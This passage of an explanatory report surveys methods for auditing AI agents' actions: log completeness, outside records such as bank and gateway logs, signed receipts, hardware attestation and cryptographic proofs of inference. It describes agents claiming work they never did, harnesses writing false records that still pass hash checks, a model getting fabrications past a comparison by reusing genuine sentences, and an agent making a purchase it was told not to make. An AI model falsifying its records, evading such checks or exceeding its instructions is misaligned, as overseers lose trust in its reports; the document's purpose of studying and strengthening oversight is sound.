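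If actions can go unlogged, the audited party cannot fix that by signing its log entries, chaining them with hashes or giving checkpoints to outsiders. The signatures and hashes remain valid even when an action was never logged. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which a hash chain over a harness's own log flagged none of 28 injected omissions and fabrications.

A claim that every action complied is easier to refute than to confirm. If the log of approvals is complete for the relevant period, one recorded action without an approval disproves the claim. To confirm it, the auditor needs independent records that would have revealed any violation. The corollaries give only necessary conditions for confirming the claim. Zhao and colleagues note that sufficient evidence requires more, such as a gateway that no action can bypass. Anderson's panel required this property, called complete mediation,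 of a reference monitor.

The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is doubtful, since agents often claim work they haven't done. The corollaries hold without it, because allowing invented actions only adds more possible worlds. But an entry in the agent's own log would no longer prove that the action happened, so the auditor would also need an independent record of the action to refute a claim.

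The requirement that the auditor never be wrong is also stricter than most relying parties need. Suppose the firm compared a year's log with its bank statements and found 3 payments missing out of 120,000. If omissions continue at that rate and are independent, next month's log of 10,000 payments has about a 78% chance of being complete. The lemma doesn't rule out such an estimate, but the firm could make it only because it had the bank's records. The estimate would also be useless if the operator started hiding payments once the firm stopped comparing the records.

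### The email case

Zhao and colleagues apply these ideas to an invented teaching example, in which a firm's agent reads, summarises and emails documents from a folder. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email". They argue that before anyone can check this claim, it must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

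The revised claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires a grant, which is a permission from the firm's authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. The revised claim is narrower than the original because it excludes emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once.

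The evidence comes from the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants and the log of a mail gateway that every external email must pass. The case goes through five states of the evidence:

| State | What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration, which lets it email any domain and includes an approval step | Undecidable for March, because a configuration does not record emails |
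| B | An email with the same recipient and attachment in all three logs; a person approved the grant at 10:02:11 and the gateway delivered the email at 10:02:15 | This email complied, but the March claim still depends on the others |
| C | An email to a press address, with a confirmation from the agent's chat interface but no grant in a complete server log | This email violated P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
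| D | An email with no grant in the agent's log; the server's log for that hour is missing | Undecidable for this email |
| E | A valid, signed agent log containing three emails, and a gateway log containing four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

No grant appears in the surviving records in state C or state D. In state C, the server's log is complete, so the absence of an entry shows that no grant existed. In state D, a grant may have been in the hour of records that the firm lost during a storage migration. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider it an error to report a violation of P-7 in state D, and treat the lost records as a separate record-keeping failure.

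An operator with something to hide has an incentive to lose records. Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the relevant information. A relying party could address this in its contract by treating a claim as failed whenever the operator has lost a record it agreed to keep.

The confirmation from the user in state C is not independent evidence of approval, because the agent's own interface recorded it. The user may well have wanted to send the email. Even a valid grant would not show whether the person understood what they were approving.

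In state E, the agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The email is a violation if the agent sent it and the server log is complete and has no matching grant, but it is outside the claim if a person sent it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gateway record which program sends each message. Someone could also have rewritten the agent's log chain, because nobody outside the operator holds a checkpoint.

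All three records come from departments of the same firm. They may be independent enough for the firm's directors, who want to know whether the team running the agent followed the policy, but they would be much less convincing to a client who suspects the firm itself.

Zhao and colleagues ran no agent and did not test the method, so the case shows how to reach a verdict but not how often auditors would reach the right one or obtain the necessary records. Zhao and colleagues propose a test in which researchers plant known violations, delete some of the records and count the correct and incorrect verdicts.

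### Two designs for agent logs

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines a hash chain with Merkle trees and a public blockchain. The software intercepts each tool call and records what the agent proposed, which rules the system checked, who approved the action, what ran and what changed. It also records the sources the agent used, the software versions and any agent that delegated the task. After every 100 events in the standard setup, it builds a Merkle tree, links the root to the previous one and publishes the resulting 32-byte hash on the blockchain.

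Publishing the hashes on a blockchain lets the parties to a dispute check a record without agreeing beforehand whose copy to trust. The operator still has to supply the events and the inclusion proofs, since the blockchain contains only hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that publication would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network. The recorder took about 48 microseconds per event, which is negligible compared with the duration of most tool calls.

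In one test, researchers edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a synthetic log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing those at the final entry because no later entry contained its hash. Adding Merkle trees caught all of them. Neither method detected a second, internally consistent version of the log, but comparing it with the published hashes did every time.

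These results concern integrity, and the test did not include actions that never reached the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. If an operator suppresses an event before the recorder seals a batch, the published hash will still be valid for the shortened batch. Under the coverage and completeness corollaries, the log therefore cannot support a claim that every action complied, even with its checkpoints on a public blockchain.

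By default, the recorder's approval field can be a line of text that the operator's own system wrote. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that in real deployments the field carry a cryptographic signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action. The signature or token is independent evidence of the approval if neither the agent nor its operator can produce it.

NovaFabric packages each agent run into a signed file, called a capsule, with a timestamp from an outside authority. A Merkle log with cosigned checkpoints can reveal that a capsule is missing, but only if the capsule had entered the log. Seyedkazemi Ardebili states that anyone with the signing key can sign a false capsule and that no later check will detect it. The guarantee therefore depends on the key holder's honesty and on software that captures events accurately.

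One of NovaFabric's design rules is that recording must never delay or stop the agent. The software may drop or summarise events while the agent keeps running if it cannot reach the service that collects its records or if its local storage fills up. This is sensible for software meant to observe a working system, but a relying party that needs a complete log would want the agent to stop when recording fails.

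In ten test scenarios, NovaFabric captured every expected model call and every expected tool call made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. But its completeness score was only 0.652 (95% confidence interval ±0.064) when measured against all the types of evidence each scenario was supposed to produce. Seyedkazemi Ardebili attributes the shortfall to event types the software does not yet capture. Calculating the score required knowing what each scenario should contain, which an auditor with only the log would not know.

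NovaFabric can also require two different keys to approve the release of an agent to users. This prevents someone with only one key from both proposing and approving the release, but one person may hold both keys. Checking that two people took part requires evidence of who controls each key.

Certificate Transparency encourages complete logging by requiring browsers to reject any certificate that lacks a signed timestamp from a log. An authority could still issue a certificate without logging it, but the certificate would be of little use. A bank could likewise refuse any payment order without a signed receipt from a log that the agent's operator does not control. The agent then could not make a payment through that bank without first submitting the order to the log. This wouldn't work for an action such as deleting a file on the operator's own machine, because no outside party has to accept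 the deletion.

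## Records kept by a party the agent does not control

An outside record of an agent's action often already exists, such as a bank's books or a mail gateway's log. A record keeper that the audited party does not control is called a second writer. An auditor needs the second writer's record to find omissions, because the audited party's own records can look the same whether or not it left something out.

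### Comparing two records in both directions

The firm can test occurrence and completeness together by pairing each entry in its agent's log with an entry in the bank's record. If A is the set of payments in the agent's log and B is the set in the bank's record, two groups are left over:

- B \ A, the payments that only the bank recorded. The agent's log omitted them.
- A \ B, the payments that only the agent's log contains. The agent or its harness invented them.

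An altered entry appears in both groups. If someone changes $4,000 to $400 in the log, neither the bank's $4,000 payment nor the log's $400 payment has a match in the other record.

These conclusions hold only where both records should contain the same actions. A real payment by company card won't be on the bank account statement, and an order from 31 March may not reach the bank's books until 1 April. The firm has to rule out such explanations before it calls an entry invented. Comparing the records also won't reveal a payment missing from both, so the firm has to know that there is no third route for payments.

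An agent's log can be matched to an outside party's records only if the entries in both have enough detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows a call to a database but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct what happened. Similarly, three transfers logged without amounts or recipients could match almost any three debits on a bank statement.

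### Who can check a harness's record?

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much an outsider can learn from the records of coding agents. They first audited sixteen agent frameworks for any record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None kept one, though three kept an append-only log that the framework itself wrote. A language model made these judgements from the source code and had to quote the file and line behind each one. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the other. The audit excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

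The researchers then ran five of the harnesses on fourteen software-repair tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. The agents used models from three companies. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were used for 140 runs each, and GPT-5.5 for 84 runs on three of the harnesses. The researchers registered their procedures and predictions before each experiment. Of 59 predictions for the later experiments, 45 were correct as written.

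Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers made a harness called aider keep false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a paragraph claiming that the agent had rerun the tests and all of them had passed. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs, because the harness had computed it over the false text.

The researchers also gave records to three models and a panel of people. Some of these readers had to name the software fault the agent had worked on. Separately, the researchers made one careful change to a copy of each of 115 records and asked readers whether the record they saw had been altered.

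| Reader | Named the fault | Called altered copies altered | Called unaltered records altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel, by majority | 11 of 14 runs | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five unaltered records. Claude wrongly flagged few records but missed half of the alterations. A reader's good explanation of what went wrong is therefore weak evidence that it would have noticed a false record.

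The models also misjudged the evidence for their own answers. Claude classified 87% of the passages it cited as based on something other than the agent's own words, but only 69% met that description under a mechanical rule. The gaps for DeepSeek and Gemini were 46 and 55 percentage points. Five human annotators' classifications matched the rule's on 82 of 100 sampled passages, so errors in the rule are unlikely to explain gaps that large.

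Omissions were particularly hard to notice. When the researchers asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of the 13 honest ones. It recognised the added paragraph about passing tests in all 14 cases, probably because the records contained no output from such a test. But when asked only what had happened in the run, it repeated the paragraph each time as the agent's own report.

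### A ledger outside the harness

Dai and colleagues then added a second writer to the ledger. A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so they recorded its calls and actions. A proxy logged every request to the model and every reply, while other software logged each process that started and each file that changed. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the harness could reach the model only through the proxy and could not access the part of the ledger that held these records.

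Software can compare the record with the ledger without a reader's judgement. A short rule for each record format divides the record into units, such as one piece of model text or the output of one tool. The software then looks for each unit of either one in the other. A list exempts text that a harness legitimately writes without sending it to the model.

For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers fixed the rules and exemptions before any of the records existed. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. When the researchers paired clean records with the ledger of a different task, the comparison flagged every one, which shows that the rules were not too lenient to flag anything.

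The result is much stronger evidence because the rules were fixed in advance. In an earlier test on the DeepSeek runs, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exemptions named beforehand. The number of clean records flagged fell to 1 only after the researchers read the records and added exemptions.

They later ran the remaining two harnesses with GPT-5.5 under the same fixed rules. The comparison caught 52 of 56 alterations. The preregistered scoring script counted only 47 because it could not properly read one harness's database format. The comparison again raised no false alarms, so there were none in all 140 clean records. If those records were independent, the false-alarm rate would be below about 2% with 95% confidence. But the records came from only fourteen tasks, so the uncertainty is greater, and an operator with 10,000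 runs a month might still have many false alarms to investigate.

A model that had the rules and the ledger also tried to get fabrications through the comparison. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded, because the software checked only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger. A stricter version that counted repetitions caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

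### Tool calls missing from SWE-agent's records

The ledger also revealed gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When GPT-5.5 sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but the record it saved contained neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. The same thing happened when a call included an argument that SWE-agent did not accept.

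GPT-5.5 sent 412 tool calls in 28 runs of unmodified SWE-agent, and 37 of them (9%) were missing from the saved records. Of the missing calls, 21 had arrived with other calls, 14 had an argument that was not accepted, and Dai and colleagues could not explain the other 2. Calls were missing from the records of 19 of the 28 runs, and nothing in those records indicated the gaps.

Refused calls do not run, so these gaps omit little of what the agent changed. But they matter to someone investigating what it tried to do. If the agent had asked to delete a database and SWE-agent had refused for one of these reasons, the record would not have included the attempt.

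### How separate the second writer has to be

Two records can agree because they contain the same falsehood. In one experiment, researchers changed a failing test's output to a pass before it reached the model or the harness's record, so the log of model traffic also contained the false result. The fault remained unfixed in two of these runs. Claude recognised this both times from the harness's record alone, but when it also had the log of model traffic, it concluded both times that the agent had fixed the fault.

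The process log exposed the deception because it recorded the test program's exit code, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded. It revealed the false pass in all 11 runs that had a failure to disguise and raised no alarm in 14 control runs. However, exit codes don't show what a program printed. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the comparison missed a change to the last test output because the harness had never sent that output to the model.

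The ledger also has to be independent of whichever party is distrusted. Dai and colleagues assume that the operator is honest, which suits an operator investigating its own harness. A customer who distrusts the operator needs a record from someone else, and the company that supplies the model may have one. OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the main GPT-5.5 test matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, copies were available for only 72% and 74% of the calls. The researchers retrieved the copies by call identifier, so a suspicious customer would also want to get the list of identifiers from the model company.

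Even if the second writer is honest, a match between the two records shows only that the harness recorded the model's words faithfully. If the model falsely reports that it has paid the paper merchant, both records will contain the false report, and refuting it will require the bank's record.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends against using "verified" on its own. A report should identify who did the checking, what evidence they used, how independent they were of the agent, and when they stopped checking. If full independence is impossible, the report should state the assumptions that the agent and the checker share.

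### Receipts from the service that receives the call

A bank, a mail provider or a shop is often better placed than the operator to record an agent's action, because it receives the request directly. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that such services sign receipts for the agent's owner. His protocol, Sello, would handle a payment for the firm like this:

1. The agent sends the bank a payment order with an authorization token, a signed file that allows it to act for the firm. The token includes the firm's public encryption key. Anyone who replaces that key invalidates the token's signature.
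2. The bank makes or refuses the payment. It then writes a receipt containing the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the order and the bank's response.
3. The bank encrypts the receipt with the firm's public key. Only the holder of the matching private key, which the firm keeps, can decrypt it.
4. The bank signs the encrypted receipt with its own private key. The agent and its operator don't have this key, so they cannot forge a receipt from the bank.
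5. The bank publishes the receipt in a public log built on a Merkle tree, with outside witnesses who cosign the root.
6. The firm finds the receipt by hashing the token and searching the log for the result, which the receipt carries unencrypted. It checks the inclusion proof and the bank's signature, then decrypts the contents.

The receipt contains a hash of the payment order rather than the order itself. If the operator later supplies the order, the firm can hash it and compare the result with the receipt to detect a substitute. The operator could still refuse to supply it, and the receipt would then show that the bank had accepted a payment order but not the amount. A service can add other fields to the receipt, and a bank would do well to add the amount and the recipient.

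A thief who stole the bank's signing key could backdate a receipt, so Sello checks whether the key was still valid when the public log added the receipt. Receipts logged before the bank revoked the key remain valid, including any that the thief published between the theft and the revocation.

The receipts require little computation and storage. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, not counting the time to send it to a public log. Each signed receipt took up 467 bytes.

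The design also depends on who issues the token. An operator who issued it could insert its own encryption key, and the firm could not then read the bank's receipts. Figuera's threat model assumes an attacker lacks the services' signing keys and the owner's private key, but does not mention the issuer's key. The firm should therefore issue the tokens itself or choose an issuer the operator does not control.

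### Receipts from the agent's own platform

Other designs put the signing key closer to the agent. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) describes a wrapper around an agent's tools that hashes the input and output of every call. A trusted local service, the Verifier Stack, signs the hashes as a receipt. Audit agents, which are small models and rule-based programs, compare the receipts with a file that sets out what the agent may do. If an action looks suspicious, they can make the agent explain it, and a controller can pause the agent or block its tools.

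Signed receipts can protect the operator from its own agent, provided the agent can't reach the signing key or use a tool outside the wrapper. They give a customer little protection from the operator, who runs the signing service. The operator could sign a receipt for a payment that never happened, or turn off the wrapper so that a real payment leaves no receipt. A receipt from the bank would be much harder for the operator to fake.

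Gupta tested the system over 150 episodes and reports that it took just under 12 seconds on average to detect a violation, compared with 21.8 seconds for a simpler log monitor. Other figures are less certain because the paper's text and table disagree. The false-alarm rate is under 7% in the text and 9% in the table, and the time from detection to correction is about 6 seconds in the text and 9.2 in the table. The signed receipts allowed a perfect reconstruction of the agent's actions in 85% of episodes, which is surprisingly low given that every tool call is supposed to produce a receipt. The measures do not show whether an operator could forge a receipt.

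*Agent Authenticator* (2026) takes an intermediate approach. A separate program on the agent's machine must sign every call that uses a credential, and it logs each call it signs or refuses. With every call, it also sends the service the latest hash of its log, which would expose any later attempt to rewrite the log. An administrator can stop the program, but this leaves a detectable gap in the messages it regularly signs to show that it is running.

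| Design | Who writes the record | Whom a customer of the operator must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta's receipts | A service on the agent's platform | The operator |
| *Agent Authenticator* | A separate program on the agent's machine, with hashes held by outside services | Whoever controls the program and its key, for the truth of new entries |
| Dai and colleagues' ledger | Software around the harness | The operator, unless the model company supplies its own copies |
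| Sello | The service that receives the call | That service, the token's issuer, and the log that returns search results |

### Actions that leave no outside record

If an agent deletes the firm's supplier files from the operator's own server, no outside service receives a request, so Sello produces no receipt. The firm would see the same empty log if the agent had done nothing. The log would also show nothing under the firm's token if the agent had used another account at the same service.

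Figuera suggests selected services could send the owner a signal every few seconds while the agent is working. If the signals stopped, the owner would know somebody might be suppressing receipts. But a bank's signals would keep arriving while the agent deleted local files, so they could not reveal the deletion.

*Agent Authenticator* accepts reports of local actions from the agent's own software and labels them "runtime-reported". The label at least keeps readers from mistaking them for independent evidence. For independent evidence, someone other than the operator could run the machine and log its processes and file changes, as the ledger in *Hearsay* does. The firm could also keep the files with an outside storage company that records every deletion. Zhao and colleagues recommend this kind of change for consequential actions, which would go through a component that the agent doesn't control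 and that writes the second record.

Receipts that exist can still fail to reach the owner. A log that holds twenty matching receipts might return only ten, and each of those ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests that the log sign a statement that its answer is complete, that the owner download and search the whole log, or that services publish in several logs. A service could also number the receipts for each token. The owner would then notice if number 14 were missing, but not if the latest one were.

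### Services that collude or decline to take part

A receipt proves that the service signed it, but what it says may be false. Suppose a dishonest supplier and the operator agree to invent an order for 500 boxes of paper. The operator adds the order to the agent's log, and the supplier signs a matching receipt. Reconciling the log with the receipts then finds no discrepancy in either direction.

Figuera proposes looking for other parties who should have seen the same event. A real paper order would usually leave records with a bank and a delivery company too, and the supplier would need their help to fake those. This works less well for an action that involves only one service, such as a database search. Sello assumes that at least one of the services an agent calls is honest, but that service can expose a false receipt only if it should have a record of the event.

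A more immediate problem is that services have little reason to issue receipts. Figuera puts Sello's adoption in 2026 at zero. A service would have to maintain signing keys and publish evidence that a customer could later use against it. He suggests that services might take part if the law required receipts, if payment systems settled only transactions that had them, or if customers would pay more for a service that provided them.

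In the meantime, relying parties can use ordinary business records, such as bank statements and order confirmations from shops. These may lack Sello's signatures and public log, but they come from outside the operator if the firm receives them directly. Zhao and colleagues advise buyers to ask a vendor which party writes each record and whether the buyer or its appointed auditor can obtain it.

### Shared accounts and missing instructions

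If a bookkeeper and an agent share a login, the bank's record can be accurate and still not show which of them made a payment. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for securing agents' actions, therefore requires each receipt to distinguish the person the agent acts for, the service account it uses and the particular agent. When the agent's platform supplies those labels, the bank still relies on the platform to get them right. Giving the bookkeeper and the agent separate credentials would let the bank itself record which of them made each payment.

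Knowing which agent acted may not settle the main dispute. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one, and the shop accepts the order because the user gave the agent general access to the account weeks earlier. The shop has a record of a valid order from the user's account, the payment service has a record of the charge, and the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

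Luitel proposes that the provider turn each request into specific limits, have the user approve them, and sign the result. A random task reference would link these limits to every request the agent makes. The shop would check the limits at checkout and refuse any purchase that exceeds them, and each company would keep the task reference with its own records. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already creates some of this evidence, but it doesn't specify how long companies must keep it or who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its limits.

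The proposal gives the provider an important role in recording the user's approval. If the user later accuses the provider of changing the limits, the provider's signature on them will not show whether it did. The user would need to sign the limits too, or keep a copy that the provider can't alter.

### The privacy cost of a second record

A second record creates another place from which private information can leak. A mail gateway that stores every attachment would help an auditor, but it would also hold a copy of every medical report and contract the agent sent. Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping only the fields needed to decide the claim, and limiting access and retention. For a rule about which attachment a person approved, the gateway can store the file's hash instead of the file.

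An auditor can't tell from a hash whether the original document identified a patient. A hash also may not hide the original if it is easy to guess. For example, someone who knows that a hashed entry is a whole-dollar amount below $10,000 can hash every possible amount and find the match. Sello avoids the guessing problem by encrypting the hashes along with the rest of the receipt.

Even with encryption, anyone reading Sello's public log can see which service signed a receipt and which receipts share a token. If one token produced receipts from a cancer clinic every Tuesday, an observer could infer a course of treatment and would need only one clue to identify the owner. Luitel's task references create a similar risk, so he recommends making them short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in the task. Replacing Sello's tokens often would also make activity harder to link, but the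 owner would have to keep every old token to find past receipts. If the owner loses the private key, all past receipts become unreadable.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends giving people different views of the same evidence. An auditor might see the policy version, the agent's permissions and any overrides. A person affected by an action would see only that action, the stated reason for it, the responsible company and how to seek a remedy. If a hospital agent emailed hundreds of patients, one patient could confirm what it sent about her without learning who the others were.

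## Hardware attestation and cryptographic proof

A relying party can ask for evidence of which program ran instead of records of what the system did. Suppose the operator runs the payment gateway on a server that the firm can't inspect, and promises that the gateway refuses every order above $10,000. If the firm could confirm that the server is running the gateway program it has reviewed, it could rely on that limit without reading a log. The evidence could come from hardware attestation, in which the server's chip signs a statement identifying the program, or from a cryptographic proof, which lets the firm check mathematically that the program produced a given output.

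### Attestation step by step

Attestation requires a part of the machine that the operator can't control. Some processors provide one as part of a trusted execution environment, which runs a program in encrypted memory that the machine's other software cannot read or secretly change. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe AMD's version. If the gateway ran inside it, the firm would check it like this:

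1. The firm, or an expert it trusts, reviews the gateway's code and calculates the measurement that the code should produce.
2. When the server launches the gateway, a separate security processor on the chip hashes the starting contents of its memory, one block at a time. Each hash also covers the one before, as in a hash chain. The last hash is the measurement, and changing a single byte or loading the blocks in a different order would change it.
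3. The firm sends a fresh random number as a challenge. The gateway passes this to the security processor, along with a hash of the public key for its encrypted connections.
4. The security processor signs a report that contains the measurement and whatever the gateway passed to it. It derives the signing key from secrets that AMD built into that particular chip.
5. The firm checks the signature through a chain of certificates that ends at AMD's root key. It then checks the measurement, the challenge, the connection key and settings such as whether debugging is off.

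Without the challenge, the operator could replace the gateway and keep sending an old report. Without the connection key, it could forward reports from an honest server while another server handled the payments.

The measurement covers only what the server loads at launch. If the gateway later opens a file of approved payees, the operator could add a payee to that file without changing the measurement. To prevent this, the gateway's code has to check the file's hash or signature before using it. An agent's instructions and model need the same check if they load after launch.

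The firm can also delegate the checking. IETF's *RFC 9334* describes a common architecture for attestation in which a separate verifier appraises the evidence for the relying party. In one of its examples, a bank may refuse any system whose condition it cannot confirm. The firm's bank could likewise accept payment orders only from the attested gateway, which would also prevent the agent from using other routes to that account.

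### Trust in the manufacturer and the building

Attestation lets the firm stop trusting the operator's software, but it requires the firm to trust AMD. The firm has to assume that AMD's chips have no back door, that its security processor has no exploitable flaw and that nobody has stolen its root keys. Asad and colleagues describe this as concentrating trust in one party instead of spreading it over many. They also report that researchers combined several firmware flaws in the first generation of these chips to extract the secret behind the signing keys, which was enough to forge attestation reports.

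The firm also has to trust whoever houses the machine. In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems, then forge reports that pass the standard checks. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, the researchers also broke attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, which would let someone run a model without the protections described in the report.

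AMD and Intel both replied that their products are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. Intel kept to its earlier statement in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are out of scope.

Attestation is therefore weak evidence against an operator who keeps the server in its own office. It is much stronger if the server is in a guarded data centre that the operator can't enter, because, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes, these attacks require someone to reach the machine. But an attestation report doesn't necessarily reveal where the machine is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer whose company builds on this technology, treats custody of the machine as a separate claim that needs its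 own signature. Intel has published a way for a hosting company to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, though the tools for it had not been released when the post appeared. With such a signature, the hosting company becomes a trusted intermediary, and the firm relies on that company's locks and guards and on its refusal to help the operator.

### Checking a computation without repeating it

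A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the machine. The operator runs the program and computes a proof that the output is correct, and the firm checks the proof on its own computer. This is useful only if checking takes much less work than running the program.

A test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s shows how that is possible. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the operator claims that the product of matrices A and B is C. The firm picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether:

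A(Br) = Cr

For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, multiplying A and B the ordinary way takes about 69 billion individual multiplications, while the test takes about 50 million. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime p and r is random, a wrong C passes the test with a probability of at most 1/p, which is about one in 2 billion for a prime near 2 billion.

Proof systems for whole models use more elaborate random tests that also link each layer to the next. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). It then derives the tests' random choices from a hash of what it has committed to, so it can't choose convenient tests, and anyone can check the finished proof later without contacting it. In a zero-knowledge proof, the checker learns nothing except that the claim is true, so the operator can keep the weights secret.

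The firm no longer has to trust the operator or a chip manufacturer, but it still relies on the cryptography and on the program that checks the proof. Solberg (2026) calculates a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for *Sable*, a proof system for language models. This is roughly the chance that a false claim passes the checks. The calculation assumes an idealised hash function and does not account for bugs.

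Proofs also require exact arithmetic. Models normally run on rounded decimal numbers, and the results can vary slightly with the order of the calculations. Sable therefore converts the model to use only integers. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the converted and original versions agreed on the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Two other converted models came within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. The conversion may be good enough for many tasks, but the proof covers only the converted model, so the operator has to use that version for the firm's actual payments.

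### What a proof costs

The computation needed to prove an inference has fallen quickly. *zkLLM*, a system from 2024, took around 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, March 2026) still put the typical overhead of a full proof at 1,000 or more times the original computation. Solberg reports an overhead of 41 to 50 times. On one graphics processor, Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove a 4,096-token sequence from the 32-billion-parameter model, which cost 6.4 cents. Solberg works for the company that built Sable, but the code and the measurement scripts are public.

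Other recent systems have similar limits. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 57 tokens a minute for a model with only 0.27 billion parameters, though on an ordinary processor. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), on proofs of training, reports times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token challenge on models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters.

Suppose the firm's agent processes 4,096 tokens for each payment. Proving all 10,000 payments in a month with Sable would cost about $640. The firm would have to download about 1.4 terabytes of proofs and use 53 hours of processor time to check them. That may be acceptable for payments, but an agent often calls its model many times per task, and each call would need its own proof.

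Sable is also not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. At the firm's rate, producing that many would take two months. Anthropic's FlashProve avoids this problem but proves less in other respects. The comparison below comes from Solberg, who has an interest in its outcome.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 32 billion parameters, nearly all used for each token | 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion |
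| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| What a proof covers | The whole reply, including random choices of words and where the reply stopped | One token by default; optionally every token, by a looser test |
| Size of a proof | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | About 18.8 MB |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

Cutting a reply short can change its meaning. If a model wrote "Pay the invoice once the merchant confirms the new account", an operator could cut the sentence after "invoice". According to Solberg, FlashProve would accept the result as a shorter reply.

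The June 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes proof systems for language models as early-stage infrastructure that cannot yet simply replace ordinary high-volume service. Sable and FlashProve are more capable than the systems it discusses, but a 41-fold overhead still supports that view.

### Re-running a sample

Repeating some of the computation usually takes less computing power. If the model is public, an auditor can run it on the same input and compare the outputs. *DiFR* (2025) offers a way to allow for the small numerical differences between honest runs. It could detect within 300 tokens that an operator had substituted a model compressed to 4-bit numbers. Ong's *TOPLOC* describes fingerprints of the computation that use 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. An auditor with the model can check them faster than the operator produced the text, and the method made no errors in the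 paper's tests.

In Anchuri and colleagues' method, an auditor checks only part of each computation. The operator uses a Merkle tree to commit to the value of every unit in the network. The auditor picks an output unit at random, recalculates its value from the units that feed into it, then picks one of those and repeats the check until it reaches the input. The auditor follows a whole path because a substituted model often differs from the real one only in the later layers, so checking a single random unit could easily miss the substitution.

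One method has the auditor check only parts of the operator's computation, which takes the operator milliseconds instead of minutes. In experiments, it reliably exposed models that behaved very differently from the promised one. It does not establish that every step was correct, and the evidence that it would catch a more cunning operator is limited to a few failed forgery strategies. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) instead applies full cryptographic proofs to randomly selected layers. It has been shown to work on a 70-billion-parameter model, but only in a single run. In both methods, the operator must commit to the computation before learning which parts the auditor will check, because otherwise it could do only those parts honestly.

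An auditor can also sample whole requests. *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives the number needed. If the operator cheats on a share α of requests, each check of a dishonest request exposes it with probability d, and the auditor accepts a probability η of missing the cheating altogether, then:

N = log η / log(1 − αd)

The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total number of requests. If an operator cheats on 10% of requests, a test that detects only 1% of the dishonest requests it checks needs about 3,000 checks to have a 95% chance of catching the operator at least once. A full proof detects practically all of them, so 29 checks are enough, and with Sable these would cost less than $2. But random sampling works well only if the operator cheats regularly. If the operator falsifies one payment out of 10,000, a random sample of 29 has only a 0.3% chance of including it. The firm would do better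 to require a proof for every unusually large payment.

### A correct computation that pays the wrong account

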